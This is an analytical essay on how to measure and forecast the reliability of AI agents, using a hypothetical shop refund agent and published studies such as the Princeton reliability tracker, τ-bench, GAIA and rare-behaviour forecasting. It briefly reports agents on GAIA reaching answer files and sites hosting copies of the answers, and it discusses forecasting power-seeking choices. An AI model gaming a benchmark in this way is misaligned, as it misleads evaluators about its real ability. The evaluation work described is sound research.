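The bound applies only to the mix of requests in the test. Suppose the agent never fails on ordinary refunds but fails on 30% of refunds for orders shipped in several parcels, and these refunds make up 2% of real requests. If the test set contains none of them, all 1,000 tests pass and the bound is 0.3%. The true failure rate is 0.6%, or 600 failures at 100,000 requests a day. A random sample of 1,000 real requests would have contained about 20 of these refunds and had a better than 99% chance of revealing the problem.

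The tests therefore have to follow the shop's operational profile. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) makes this a condition for predicting reliability from tests. It adds that engineers can't yet use reliability measured in one environment to predict reliability in another.

One way to follow the profile is to sample past traffic, as Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They randomly sampled user messages from ChatGPT conversations, kept each conversation up to the sampled message and had a new model write the next reply. Automated graders measured how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour occurred. In 60 forecasts for three releases, the predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. But for GPT-5.4, the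 forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming that the rates had not changed since the previous model.

Williams and colleagues' largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21. They predicted that one behaviour would occur 1.7 times per 100,000 conversations, and it occurred 35.2 times. Most of the error came from differences between the simulated environment and the real one, rather than from the mix of conversations. Without those differences, the largest error for that model would have been a factor of about 2.5. This matters for testing agents because their results depend heavily on their tools and the state of outside systems. Even a perfect sample of refund requests would give the wrong failure rate if the real refund tool sometimes timed out and the test copy never did.

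Clustered failures weaken the bound further. Running each of 100 requests ten times gives 1,000 runs. But if all ten runs of a request always end the same way, the 1,000 runs provide no more information than 100 would, and the bound is 3% instead of 0.3%.

Failures can also cluster in time. Suppose the payment provider has an outage on one day in fifty, and every refund fails on that day. The long-run failure rate is 2%, but 1,000 tests run on a single day have a 98% chance of finding no failures. Spreading the tests over 60 days would raise the chance of including an outage to about 70%. Pan and colleagues, in their work on reliability engineering, note that failure counts from the field may vary more than they would if failures were independent, and recommend statistical models that allow for this. Clustering also affects staffing, because an average of 300 failures a day could mean 300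 every day, or 15,000 on one day in fifty and none on the others.

### Why testing alone cannot show very high reliability

Aviation engineers faced this problem long before language models. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Its mean time to failure is about ten billion hours, so testing one copy until it failed would take over a million years on average. Testing 10,000 copies at once until one failed would still take 114 years, and a single failure would be too few to estimate the failure rate well.

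They then considered whether engineers could save time by fixing faults and extrapolating the improvement. In one experimental program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to less than 0.001 after the sixth. If that trend had continued, the program would have needed 23 fixes to reach the target, and finding the last of those faults would have taken about 340,000 years.

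Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics, which treat probability as a degree of belief that evidence can change. If an observer starts with no opinion about a system's reliability and then sees it run for time t₀ without failure, the probability that it will run for a further time t without failure is t₀ / (t₀ + t). The same formula applies to requests instead of hours. An agent that has passed 1,000 tests without a failure has a 50% chance of handling the next 1,000 requests without one, but only about a 1% chance of handling the next 100,000.

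A refund agent needs less reliability than a flight-control system and is easier to test. Butler and Finelli acknowledge that testing can be feasible for a system that receives inputs slowly in use but can process them quickly in tests. A team can run thousands of simulated refund conversations in parallel, so 300,000 tests may be affordable. But Littlewood and Strigini observe in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that when testing becomes cheap, the main doubts concern the test environment and the grading method. Agent tests already have this problem. In a study that Caban cites, success rates on τ-bench's retail tasks differed by up to 9 percentage points depending on which language model played the customer. Given a difference that large, a bound of 0.3% looks far too precise.

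Littlewood and Strigini also deny setting a fixed numerical limit. How much a team can show depends on the system, the available evidence and the confidence it wants. A team can go beyond what testing alone can support in three main ways.

A team can also use prior evidence, such as the record of earlier versions or similar systems, but its value is limited. If a development method has succeeded on all ten earlier projects, an observer with no prior opinion should give it a 92% chance of succeeding on the next. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives an example for autonomous vehicles that starts with 80% confidence in a safety claim. After 200 failure-free scenarios in a new setting, confidence rises to 84%. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old setting raises it to only 90%, and more of them would add little because the starting assumptions limit how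 much they can count. An agent with a new model may differ from its predecessor in ways that make the old record even less useful.

Restricting what the agent does can remove the need for very high reliability. Littlewood and Strigini cite British guidelines for nuclear power, which told engineers never to assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Plants therefore had separate safety mechanisms. A shop can likewise require a second check before a refund goes out. If the agent is wrong in 0.3% of cases and the check misses 1% of errors, 0.003% of refunds would be wrong, provided that the two fail independently. They often don't, because a request that is hard for one system tends to be hard for another. Pan and colleagues cite recent experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together, so using one such agent to check another would let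 through more wrong refunds than this calculation predicts.

The third option is staged release. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) explains how this works for aircraft. A new type may make only about 1,000 test flights before certification, while the fleet may eventually make hundreds of millions. At first, the regulator needs confidence only in a small fleet over about six months. If nothing goes wrong, those months provide evidence for the next six, when more aircraft will be flying. For autonomous vehicles, *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a formal version that links each stage to a cautious estimate of the chance of operating without failure for a limited period.

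After 1,000 clean tests, the refund agent has a 91% chance of handling its first 100 real requests without a failure. Releasing it in stages limits the damage after the first failure, though its chance of getting through 100,000 requests without one is still 1%. If the agent fails on 0.3% of requests and the shop takes a day to notice, the shop has about three failures to correct at 1,000 requests a day, compared with 300 at 100,000. Staging only helps if somebody notices the failures, because the shop will otherwise mistake them for successes and expand the release.

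### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Another approach is to measure how close the agent comes to failing. A model's answers to the same request vary, so a request that produces a good answer once might produce a bad one in 2% of repeated runs. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls this share the request's elicitation probability. It shows differences in risk between requests even when a single run of each would find no failures.

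The method has three steps:

1. The tester estimates the elicitation probability p of each test request, by running it many times or by calculating the probability of a particular bad output directly from the model.
2. The tester converts each probability into a score, −log(−log p). Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that for the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of requests above a given score falls roughly in a straight line.
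3. The tester fits a line to the ten highest scores and extends it. To forecast the worst of 100,000 requests, the tester reads off the score that one request in 100,000 should exceed, and converts it back into a probability.

Jones and colleagues tested this mainly on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, using several Claude models. When they forecast from 900 requests to 90,000, the predicted probability for the worst request was within a factor of ten of the true one in 86% of cases. Across all the sizes they tried, this was true in 72% of cases. The method's forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. They also used the method on multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power, where the average error was 5 percentage points. The average error was 14 points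 on the questions where a forecast is most useful, those where no test request had given the model more than a 50% chance of making the bad choice.

These results are promising, but a tenfold error is large for a release decision, since a forecast of 1% could mean 0.1% or 10%. The method can also be expensive to use on agents, because running each of 1,000 refund requests 100 times takes 100,000 full conversations. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues avoided repeated runs by calculating the probability of a fixed piece of text. That doesn't work for an agent whose failure may depend on several tool calls.

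The forecast also assumes that the straight line continues beyond the tested range and that the test requests come from the same distribution as the real ones. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the distribution changes, and their simulated deployments were at most a thousand times larger than the test sets.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, later tested the method on real user messages marked as toxic. They forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. This was a narrow test on fairly small open models, but underestimates are the dangerous errors because they make a model look safer than it is.

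A likely cause is a kind of request too rare to appear in the test set. In Schwarzer and Niekum's example, one prompt in a hundred million causes a model to comply with a harmful request. A test of a million prompts would probably contain no such prompt, while ten billion real prompts would contain about a hundred. If other prompts reveal little about how the model responds to that kind, no method of extrapolation can predict the failures. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose training the model so that its worst cases follow the line. In their two main experiments, this reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60, but the training needs examples of the rare cases.

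Testers can also search for rare failures step by step. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) take the prompts that produced the most severe results in a first sample, generate similar ones, keep those with the most severe results, and repeat. If each round keeps the top tenth, three rounds reach behaviour with a probability of about one in a thousand. They estimated the probability of extremely long answers with as few as 200 runs. But their prompts come from an artificial distribution built from another model's vocabulary, and they warn that the results do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in deployment. The method is more useful for comparing models than for predicting the number of failures in a deployment such as a shop.

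### Why severity needs separate treatment

In a failure rate, a refund that is $2 too high counts the same as a payment of $18,000 to a stranger. Suppose a shop is choosing between two agents, each of which would handle 100,000 requests a day. One overpays by $2 on 300 requests a day, and the other sends $18,000 to the wrong person once a month. Both cost the shop about $600 a day on average, but the shop can budget for the small errors and might not be able to afford a single large one. The small errors are also much easier to find in testing. A sample of 1,000 requests has a 95% chance of including at least one, but almost no chance of including the large error, which happens once in three million requests. Showing with 95% confidence that the large error is rarer than that would take about nine million tests without a failure.

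Rabanser and colleagues calculate risk by multiplying the probability that an agent breaks a rule by the average severity when it does. They leave the safety score based on this risk out of their overall reliability score, because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% could still get a good average. The safety score itself can also obscure severe violations. It gives the mildest violations a weight of 0.25 and the worst a weight of 1, so four of the mildest count as much as one of the worst.

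It is therefore better to define failures separately for each level of severity and set a limit for each. Random samples of real requests can measure how often the common, minor failures happen. Deliberately difficult tests can show whether severe failures are possible, but not how often they will happen. The shop can prevent some severe failures outright. If the refund tool rejects any payment larger than the price of the order, the agent can't pay out $18,000 for a $40 kettle, and the team can test that rule far more easily than it can test the agent.

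## Experiments that repeat runs and introduce faults

A team that has tested its refund agent on 300 requests may not know what the agent does when the order database times out, or when a customer writes in fragments full of typos. Researchers study such questions by running the same tasks several times and changing one condition at a time. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton did this with 15 language models, partly because several companies' agents had seemed capable in internal tests and then failed in public. They publish the scores on a dashboard called the *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*.

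### What the twelve metrics measure

The twelve metrics fall under four dimensions. Consistency covers how the agent behaves across repeated runs, robustness how it behaves when conditions change, predictability whether its confidence matches its results, and safety how often and how badly it breaks rules. Rabanser and colleagues chose these four because they recur in safety standards for aviation, nuclear power and other industries. Every score runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

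Outcome consistency measures whether repeated runs of a task end the same way. If a share p of the runs succeed, the task scores (2p − 1)², and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. A task scores 1 if every run succeeds or every run fails, and 0 if half succeed. If the refund agent settles a request correctly in four out of five runs, the task scores 0.36, and if it does so in three out of five, the task scores 0.04. The score tends to be too high when there are few runs. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task should score 0, but it would score 0.2 on average with five runs per task and 0.33 with three, because some tasks come out the same way each time by luck.

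Two metrics compare the agent's actions across runs. The first compares how often each type of action occurs. The second compares the order of the actions by counting the edits needed to turn one sequence into the other. Suppose the refund agent looks up the order, reads the policy and pays in one run, but reads the policy before looking up the order in the next. It scores 1 for the types of action but only 0.33 for their order, because the sequences differ in two of the three positions. The last consistency metric covers resources such as cost and time. It divides the standard deviation of each resource by its mean, averages the results, and converts the average v into a score of e^(−v). If the standard deviations average 40% of the means, the score is 0.67.

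Each of the three robustness metrics is accuracy under a changed condition divided by ordinary accuracy, with a maximum of 1. The changed conditions are tool faults, a different data format and reworded instructions. If the refund agent succeeds on 80% of requests normally and 72% when tools fail, its fault robustness is 0.90. A robustness score means little without the agent's ordinary accuracy, because an agent that succeeds on only 20% of requests in both conditions scores 1.

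To measure predictability, testers have the agent rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after each task. Calibration measures how closely the ratings match the success rate. Testers group the runs by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and the actual success rate in each group, and subtract the weighted average gap from 1. Discrimination is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher rating than a randomly chosen failure. Princeton's *Methodology* page counts ties as half, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination. It is 1 minus the average of (c − y)², where c is the confidence rating divided by 100 and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

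The table shows three versions of the refund agent, each of which settles 80 requests out of 100 correctly.

| Stated confidence | Calibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on every request | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 80% on every request | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 95% on 80 requests (76 right), 20% on the other 20 (4 right) | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.93 |

The second version has perfect calibration, but its ratings don't help the shop decide which refunds to check. With the third, the shop can send the 20 doubtful requests to staff and cut the error rate on the rest from 20% to 5%.

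The two safety metrics are compliance, the share of runs without a broken rule, and harm severity, how serious the violations are. The combined score is 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and the average severity. If the refund agent breaks a rule in 4% of conversations and the violations have an average severity of 0.5, it scores 0.98.

Because an average can hide rare disasters, Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of the overall score and instead require, as a hard constraint, that it not decline. The overall score is the unweighted average of consistency, predictability (measured only by the Brier score) and robustness. Including safety would barely lower the score even of an agent that behaved terribly. Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports that Claude 3 Haiku broke at least one rule in 64% of its runs, but giving safety equal weight would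 have lowered its overall score only from 0.70 to 0.66.

### How the experiment worked

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released the models between March 2024 and May 2026. Each model attempted two sets of tasks. The 165 questions from GAIA require web browsing, file reading or running code, and each has one short correct answer. The 26 tasks from τ-bench involve airline customer service, such as changing a booking for a simulated customer.

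According to the paper, each agent did every task five times under ordinary conditions. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to zero where the model allowed it. The remaining variation came from sources such as the load on the servers. The researchers warn that agents may be less consistent at the higher temperatures that companies often use.

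The test of sensitivity to wording used five versions of each task, which GPT-4o rewrote in the style of hurried users, with typing errors, abbreviations and missing words. The data format also changed without altering the meaning. For example, "14:00:00" became "2:00 PM", and the field "flight_number" became "flightNumber".

The researchers also injected a fault into a tool call with probability 0.2. Timeouts made up 30% of faults, server errors 25%, rate limits 20% and network failures 15%. The remaining 10% were truncated, malformed or empty results. The agents met far fewer faults than were injected because, in the published outline of the code, the software around the tool retries a failed call up to three times before reporting a problem to the agent. The retries succeed with probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. About 10% of faults (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3) get past all three, so faults reach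 the agent on about 2% of calls. An agent that makes ten calls would meet a fault in roughly one run out of five. It would get a truncated, malformed or empty result, the kind most likely to cause a silent failure, on about one call in 500.

### Small gains in the overall score

Rabanser and colleagues found that overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months, while accuracy rose steadily. Reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA. Across the 15 agents on the dashboard, average accuracy over the two benchmarks ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. The newest models there are GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, from April and May 2026. Princeton reports that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than the models they replaced.

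The range is narrow partly because robustness makes up a third of the overall score, and all 15 agents already scored between 0.84 and 0.99 on it, which left little room for improvement. An agent that fails nearly every task can also score well on consistency. A gain of a few hundredths in the overall score can therefore correspond to a large practical change, as the results for single agents on the airline tasks show. The figures below come from the Claude 3 Haiku page and from Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

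| | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.761 | 0.795 | 0.829 |
| Calibration | 0.329 | 0.728 | 0.890 |
| Discrimination | 0.411 | 0.567 | 0.720 |
| Robustness to faults | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Robustness to rewording | 1.000 | 0.872 | 1.000 |
| Compliance with rules | 0.359 | 0.949 | 0.936 |
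| Overall reliability | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.89 |

These scores seem to come from three runs per task rather than five. An accuracy of 79.5% matches 62 successes in 78 runs (26 tasks, three runs each), but no number of successes in 130 runs (five each) gives that figure. The other two columns also fit three runs per task. If so, the scores imply mixed results on seven tasks for Claude 3 Haiku, six for GPT-5.2 and five for GPT-5.5. The two GPT models therefore differ in outcome consistency by only one task, which could easily be chance.

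The number of tasks that an agent solved every time changed much more. Claude 3 Haiku solved at most three of the 26 tasks in all three runs, GPT-5.2 solved 12 or 13, and GPT-5.5 solved 18 or 19. A company choosing an agent would care about this increase, which a pass^k score would show. Outcome consistency reflects little of it because it gives a task that always fails the same credit as one that always succeeds. That is reasonable for a metric meant to be separate from capability, but readers could easily take "reliability has barely improved" to mean that agents are barely more dependable at work.

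### Consistency, confidence and faults in detail

Rabanser and colleagues describe outcome consistency as low across all models. On the dashboard, the averages over both benchmarks run from 0.55 to 0.87. These figures use a corrected formula. The preprint's formula scored a task 0 unless all its runs agreed, which made agents look less consistent than they were, so the preprint's outcome-consistency figures aren't comparable with the dashboard's.

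Agents were more consistent in the types of action they took than in the order in which they took them. They were less consistent on open-ended work. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists a consistency score of 0.84 on the airline tasks and 0.61 on GAIA, where costs and running times also tend to vary more. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways of solving a task.

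Calibration improved clearly in recent models, but discrimination did not always improve with it. On Princeton's *Provider* page for Google, calibration on GAIA rose from 0.63 for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 0.79 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, while discrimination fell from 0.77 to 0.57. The newer model's confidence matched its overall success rate more closely but was a worse guide to which answers were wrong. On the airline tasks, its discrimination was 0.52. If a shop had staff review the 20% of refunds in which such an agent was least confident, they would catch little more than 20% of the errors.

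GPT-5.5 did better on the airline tasks, at 0.72, and Rabanser and colleagues report that discrimination on those tasks has generally improved. But their curves of accuracy against confidence show that, for most models, setting aside the least confident answers on these tasks raised accuracy no more than setting aside answers at random. They single out only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 as doing modestly better. An agent's own confidence is therefore a weak basis for deciding which cases need a person, at least when the agent gives it as a single number after finishing. The researchers chose this method because ordinary users of commercial models can't see the models' internal probabilities. A second model that reads the trajectory might do better, but it would cost more.

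Most agents scored close to 1 for robustness to tool faults and changed data formats. However, they saw a fault on only about 2% of calls, so the fault result shows that they can cope with an occasional error message but does not show whether they can cope with an unreliable payment system. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only a small part of what agents encounter in use, and did not include events such as a reorganised database or a new version of a tool.

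Rewording the tasks lowered performance more. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.69 for rewording on GAIA, meaning it lost nearly a third of its successes when the same questions were phrased casually. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.88. Most of the leading models lost little on the airline tasks, where a clumsily worded request still leads to one of a few possible tool calls. On GAIA, an agent that reads a question slightly differently may start a different web search and never recover.

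Some of this loss may have occurred because the rewording changed the task. The paper describes no check that the new versions kept their meaning, apart from discarding those shorter than ten characters. In one published example, a question about the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands was reworded as a question about the population of Paris, which is easier because it removes a step. Other versions may have lost a detail and made the task harder or impossible.

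Recent models broke fewer rules, and the most common violation in every model was a wrong charge or refund. The judge was GPT-4o, which is older than most of the agents it assessed, and the researchers leave human validation to future work. They also convert the judge's grades in a way that makes violations look milder. Under the judge's instructions, exposing personal data is high severity, with a suggested grade of 6 to 8 out of 10, but those grades convert to medium severity, which has half the weight of the worst violations. If the refund agent gave one customer's address to another, the violation would probably get this lower weight.

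### How benchmark errors distort the scores

The airline part of τ-bench originally had 50 tasks, and an earlier study found errors in 24 of them. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the remaining 26 lists the kinds of error. Some answer keys had the wrong passenger details. Others required the agent to cancel a flight when the policy prohibited it. Some requests were ambiguous, and others were impossible because they referred to past dates.

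Removing the faulty tasks raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 52.8% to 71.8% and its predictability from 0.56 to 0.78. Errors in the answer key can lower predictability because they make justified confidence look like overconfidence. Suppose the refund agent handles 90 out of 100 requests correctly and always states 90% confidence, so its calibration is perfect. If the keys for 20 requests are wrong, including 18 that it handled correctly, its measured accuracy falls to 72% and its calibration score falls to 0.82.

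A wrong answer key can instead raise the consistency score, because an agent that gives the right answer every time is marked as failing every time, which counts as perfectly consistent. This may be why Rabanser and colleagues found that predictability and safety improved for almost all agents on the cleaned set, but consistency and robustness did not reliably improve. The comparison is imperfect because the 26 remaining tasks may also be easier than the 24 they removed.

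On GAIA, Princeton's researchers found that agents could look up the correct answers. The answers were in a file that the agent could open, the names of attached files revealed which benchmark it was working on, and some websites hosted copies of the answers. In many cases, an agent had gone directly to one of these sites. Copying the answer would make an agent look more accurate and probably more consistent. The scaffold also lacked a component, so every task with a spreadsheet failed, which lowered accuracy for reasons unrelated to the model. The team fixed these problems for the final version of the paper.

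### Is reliability separate from capability?

Rabanser and colleagues answer two objections to their approach. The first is that a sufficiently capable agent will also be reliable, so reliability doesn't need to be measured separately. They accept this for an agent that never fails, since it would be consistent and could truthfully claim full confidence. But current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and harder tasks keep replacing the ones they master. Two imperfect agents with the same accuracy can need very different safeguards.

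This reply is sound, but their own results show more overlap than it suggests. The six most accurate agents on the dashboard also have the six highest overall reliability scores. Part of the overlap comes from the Brier score, which rises with accuracy even if an agent can't tell its successes from its failures. An agent that succeeds on 79.5% of tasks and always states 79.5% confidence would score 0.837. GPT-5.5 scored only slightly higher on the airline tasks, at 0.844. GPT-5.2, with 60.3% accuracy, scored 0.695, when a constant 60.3% would have given it 0.761. The newer model no longer loses points through overconfidence, but most of the remaining gain reflects its higher accuracy. In an open review on PREreview, the reviewer raises the related concern that the overall score counts the same property twice if consistent models also tend to be well calibrated, and asks for an analysis of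 how the metrics correlate. The separate metrics are more informative than their average, particularly discrimination, which gives a shop information that accuracy does not.

The second objection is that reliability in this sense isn't always desirable. A brainstorming tool should give different ideas each time, and an agent that tries several routes may cope better with an unexpected obstacle than one that always follows the same steps. Rabanser and colleagues agree, and advise users to drop or reweight metrics that conflict with their purpose. The shop using the refund agent would want the same decision every time, but might not care whether the agent reads the policy before or after it looks up the order. If so, scoring the order of actions penalises the agent for a harmless difference. A shop with auditors may care about the order, because a fixed procedure is easier to check.

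The researchers also used only one scaffold for each benchmark, which limits how far the results apply to real products. As the PREreview reviewer points out, developers improve reliability mainly through the scaffold, by choosing how often to retry, what to do when a tool stays unavailable and when to involve a person. A business could put a weak model in a carefully designed scaffold and get better results than these scores suggest.

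### Changing several conditions at once

Rabanser and colleagues changed the wording, the data format and the tools separately. In use, these problems may occur together, as when a customer writes a confusing message while the booking system is failing. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) proposes measuring such combinations with a "reliability surface", R(k, ε, λ), which gives the average probability that all k runs of a task succeed when the wording has changed by an amount ε and tools fail at a level λ. At ε = 0.1, the request uses synonyms, a different date format or a new order of conditions. At ε = 0.2, it also contains irrelevant remarks and corrections partway through. At λ = 0.2, between 15% and 20% of tool calls fail.

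Gupta tested 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping, with two runs for each combination. A program judged success from the final state, as in τ-bench, so an agent could take any route to the right result. Gemini 2.0 Flash's success rate fell from 96.9% with the original wording to 88.1% at ε = 0.2. Each percentage appears to come from 160 runs that include both fault levels, which would mean failures rose from five to 19. The size of the fall is uncertain because all 160 runs used the same 20 tasks, and a few tasks that fail when reworded could account for much of it. GPT-4o's success rate was almost the same, 88.8%, and it cost 82 times as much.

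Faults lowered success rates more here than in the Princeton experiment. Going from no faults to λ = 0.2 lowered the success rate by 7.5 percentage points for ReAct, a simple scaffold in which the model alternates between reasoning and calling tools, and by 10 points for Reflexion, which also has the model review its failures before trying again. One likely reason for the larger effect is that Gupta passes the error straight to the agent without first retrying the call. ReAct recovered from 38 of 47 faults and Reflexion from 35 of 52. Gupta concludes that the simpler scaffold performs better under stress, but with so few faults the difference could be due to chance.

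Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o were also out of date well before the end of 2026, so the percentages are weak evidence about current agents. The tasks were easy even for their time. By comparison, Princeton reports that Gemini 2.0 Flash had an accuracy of only 32.0% on the original τ-bench airline tasks, some of which were faulty. The surface is more useful for planning tests than for its results.

### What stress tests show about graceful degradation

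To tell whether an agent degrades gracefully, testers need to measure its performance as conditions gradually worsen. A robustness score compares only two conditions. Suppose two refund agents each succeed on 80% of requests normally and on 72% when a fifth of tool calls fail. Both score 0.90, but if 40% of calls fail, one agent's success rate might drop to 60% and the other's to 10%. Gupta's experiment has the same weakness because it used only two fault levels. A shop could test its agent with 0%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 40% of tool calls failing and look for the level at which success falls below an acceptable minimum. Gupta calls this level the critical threshold.

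Testers also need to record how the agent fails. If the refund tool times out, one agent may stop and open a ticket while another pays the customer twice. A test that checks only for a completed refund counts both runs as failures, and the robustness ratio treats them alike. Rabanser and colleagues' safety score could distinguish the two, but the figures for the airline tasks appear to come from runs without added faults. Calculating it for the runs with faults would show whether faults only make an agent complete fewer refunds or also lead it to break rules.

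These experiments would be hard to run on live work. They need the same request several times from the same starting state, but a real customer asks for a refund once, and handling it changes the database. They also need a known correct result, and they cause failures on purpose. Companies do sometimes inject faults into live software. Gupta took the idea from Netflix, whose Chaos Monkey program does this to test whether a service keeps working. But a video service can often recover by sending a request to another server, whereas a shop can't easily get back a second $40 refund. The shop could inject faults into a shadow run instead, though only the first few steps would be a fair test.

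Offline stress tests can show how an agent reacts to a fault, but not how often the fault will happen. Pan and colleagues treat error injection as accelerated testing, in which engineers increase the stress on a system to bring out failures sooner. Engineers have to convert the resulting failure rate before it applies to normal use. Suppose the refund agent succeeds on 90% of ordinary requests and on 60% of those where a tool fails. In a test where tools fail on 20% of requests, its success rate is 84%. In a shop where they fail on 1% of requests, it would be 89.7%, and on a day when they fail on 30%, it would be 81%. The shop can measure the two success rates in a stress test, but it has to get the frequency of tool failures from its own logs.

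## Experiments that lengthen the task

Some experiments lengthen an agent's task without changing its conditions, unlike stress tests, which make the conditions worse for the same task. For the refund agent, every extra lookup or payment is another chance to make a mistake.

### How small error rates add up

Suppose a task has H dependent steps, each step succeeds with probability r, and a single mistake ruins the result. If the steps fail independently, the task succeeds with probability r^H. An agent with r = 0.99 completes 90% of ten-step tasks, 37% of 100-step tasks and 0.7% of 500-step tasks. To complete 90% of the 500-step tasks, it would need to average no more than about one mistake per 4,700 steps.

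Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, expresses the same idea as a hazard rate, which is the chance that an agent fails in the next moment if it hasn't failed so far. If the hazard rate is a constant λ, the agent's chance of getting through a task of length t is e^(−λt), and its half-life is ln 2 / λ. For r = 0.99, the half-life is 69 steps. Ord measured task length by how many minutes a person would need, using data from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The constant-hazard curve fitted the data about as well as METR's own curve.

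Under this model, doubling a task's length squares the probability of success. An agent succeeds about 80% of the time on tasks a third as long as its half-life, 90% on tasks a seventh as long, and 99% on tasks a seventieth as long. If its half-life is two hours, it is 99% reliable only on tasks that take a person less than two minutes.

### What changes the curve

Agents can notice and repair mistakes. If the agent with r = 0.99 repairs nine mistakes in ten, its effective reliability per step is 0.999, and it completes 61% of 500-step tasks instead of 0.7%. The curve has the same shape, but its half-life is ten times longer.

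The hazard may also fall during a task, for example if most failures come from misunderstanding the request at the start. A common model for this is the Weibull curve, e^(−(t/s)^k), where s sets the time scale and the hazard falls if k is below 1. With k = 0.6, an agent succeeds on 35% of tasks twice as long as its 50% length, compared with 25% under a constant hazard. But it does worse on short tasks, and reaches 99% success only on tasks about a thousandth of its 50% length.

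Mixing easy and hard tasks flattens the curve in a similar way, even if the hazard is constant within every task. Suppose half of the shop's requests have a reliability per step of 0.999 and the other half 0.95. The average success rate is 79% at ten steps, 46% at 100 and 30% at 500. Fitting a single r to the ten-step result would give an estimate of only 10% at 100 steps. At that length, almost all the successes come from the easy half.

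It is hard to tell from a success curve what happens inside a task. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord dropped the assumption of a constant hazard because Weibull fits to METR's data gave k below 1 for every model, typically about 0.6, which implies a falling hazard. But in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), Ruiqi Zhao proves that such a fit can't show that the hazard falls within a task, since a mixture of tasks with different constant hazards can produce the same curve. In a simulation where every task had a constant hazard, the fitted k was 0.53.

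Repeated runs provide some of the missing information. If the hazard is constant, succeeding twice on a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once on an equally difficult two-hour task. Two short successes are more likely than one long success if the hazard rises with length, and less likely if it falls. Zhao applied this idea to METR's data and found no evidence of a falling hazard, and some evidence of a rising one for several leading models. The analysis assumes that the first hour of a long task is as hard as a one-hour task, but this assumption failed in Zhao's own experiments with chains of arithmetic. In one, a model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when it continued to step 48.

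### Comparing short tasks with long ones

*Beyond pass@1* compares separate tasks of different lengths. Its 396 tasks fall into four groups by how long a person would need to complete them: up to 5 minutes, 5 to 30 minutes, 30 minutes to two hours, and more than two hours. Each group contains equal numbers of tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing. Ten models with downloadable weights attempted every task three times in each of two scaffolds, which produced 23,392 runs.

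In the simpler scaffold, the average success rate was 76.3% on short tasks, 59.8% on medium ones, 50.5% on long ones and 52.1% on very long ones. DeepSeek V3's rate fell from 93% to 80%, while Mistral Nemo's fell from 54% to 8%. GLM-4.5 Air scored highest on short tasks, with a lead within the margin of error, but came fourth on the longest.

One of the measures the study proposes, the reliability decay curve, plots pass^k, the chance that all k runs succeed, for each group of task lengths. But the published curves plot the success rate of single runs, so they do not show how consistency changes with task length.

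The variance amplification factor is the variance of success rates among longer tasks divided by the variance among shorter ones. The four best models had factors of about 2.4 to 2.6, and the others had 1.3 or less. The paper therefore treats a high factor as a sign of capability and advises practitioners to prefer models that have one. This is poor advice, because failing more often on longer tasks can raise a model's factor. The variance of a success-or-failure result is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of success, so it is small when p is near 100% and largest at 50%. DeepSeek V3's success rate fell from 93.3% on the shorter tasks to 83.2% on the longer ones, which alone implies a factor of 2.2, close to the reported 2.5. A model that stayed at 93.3% on longer tasks would have a factor of about 1 and would be the better choice.

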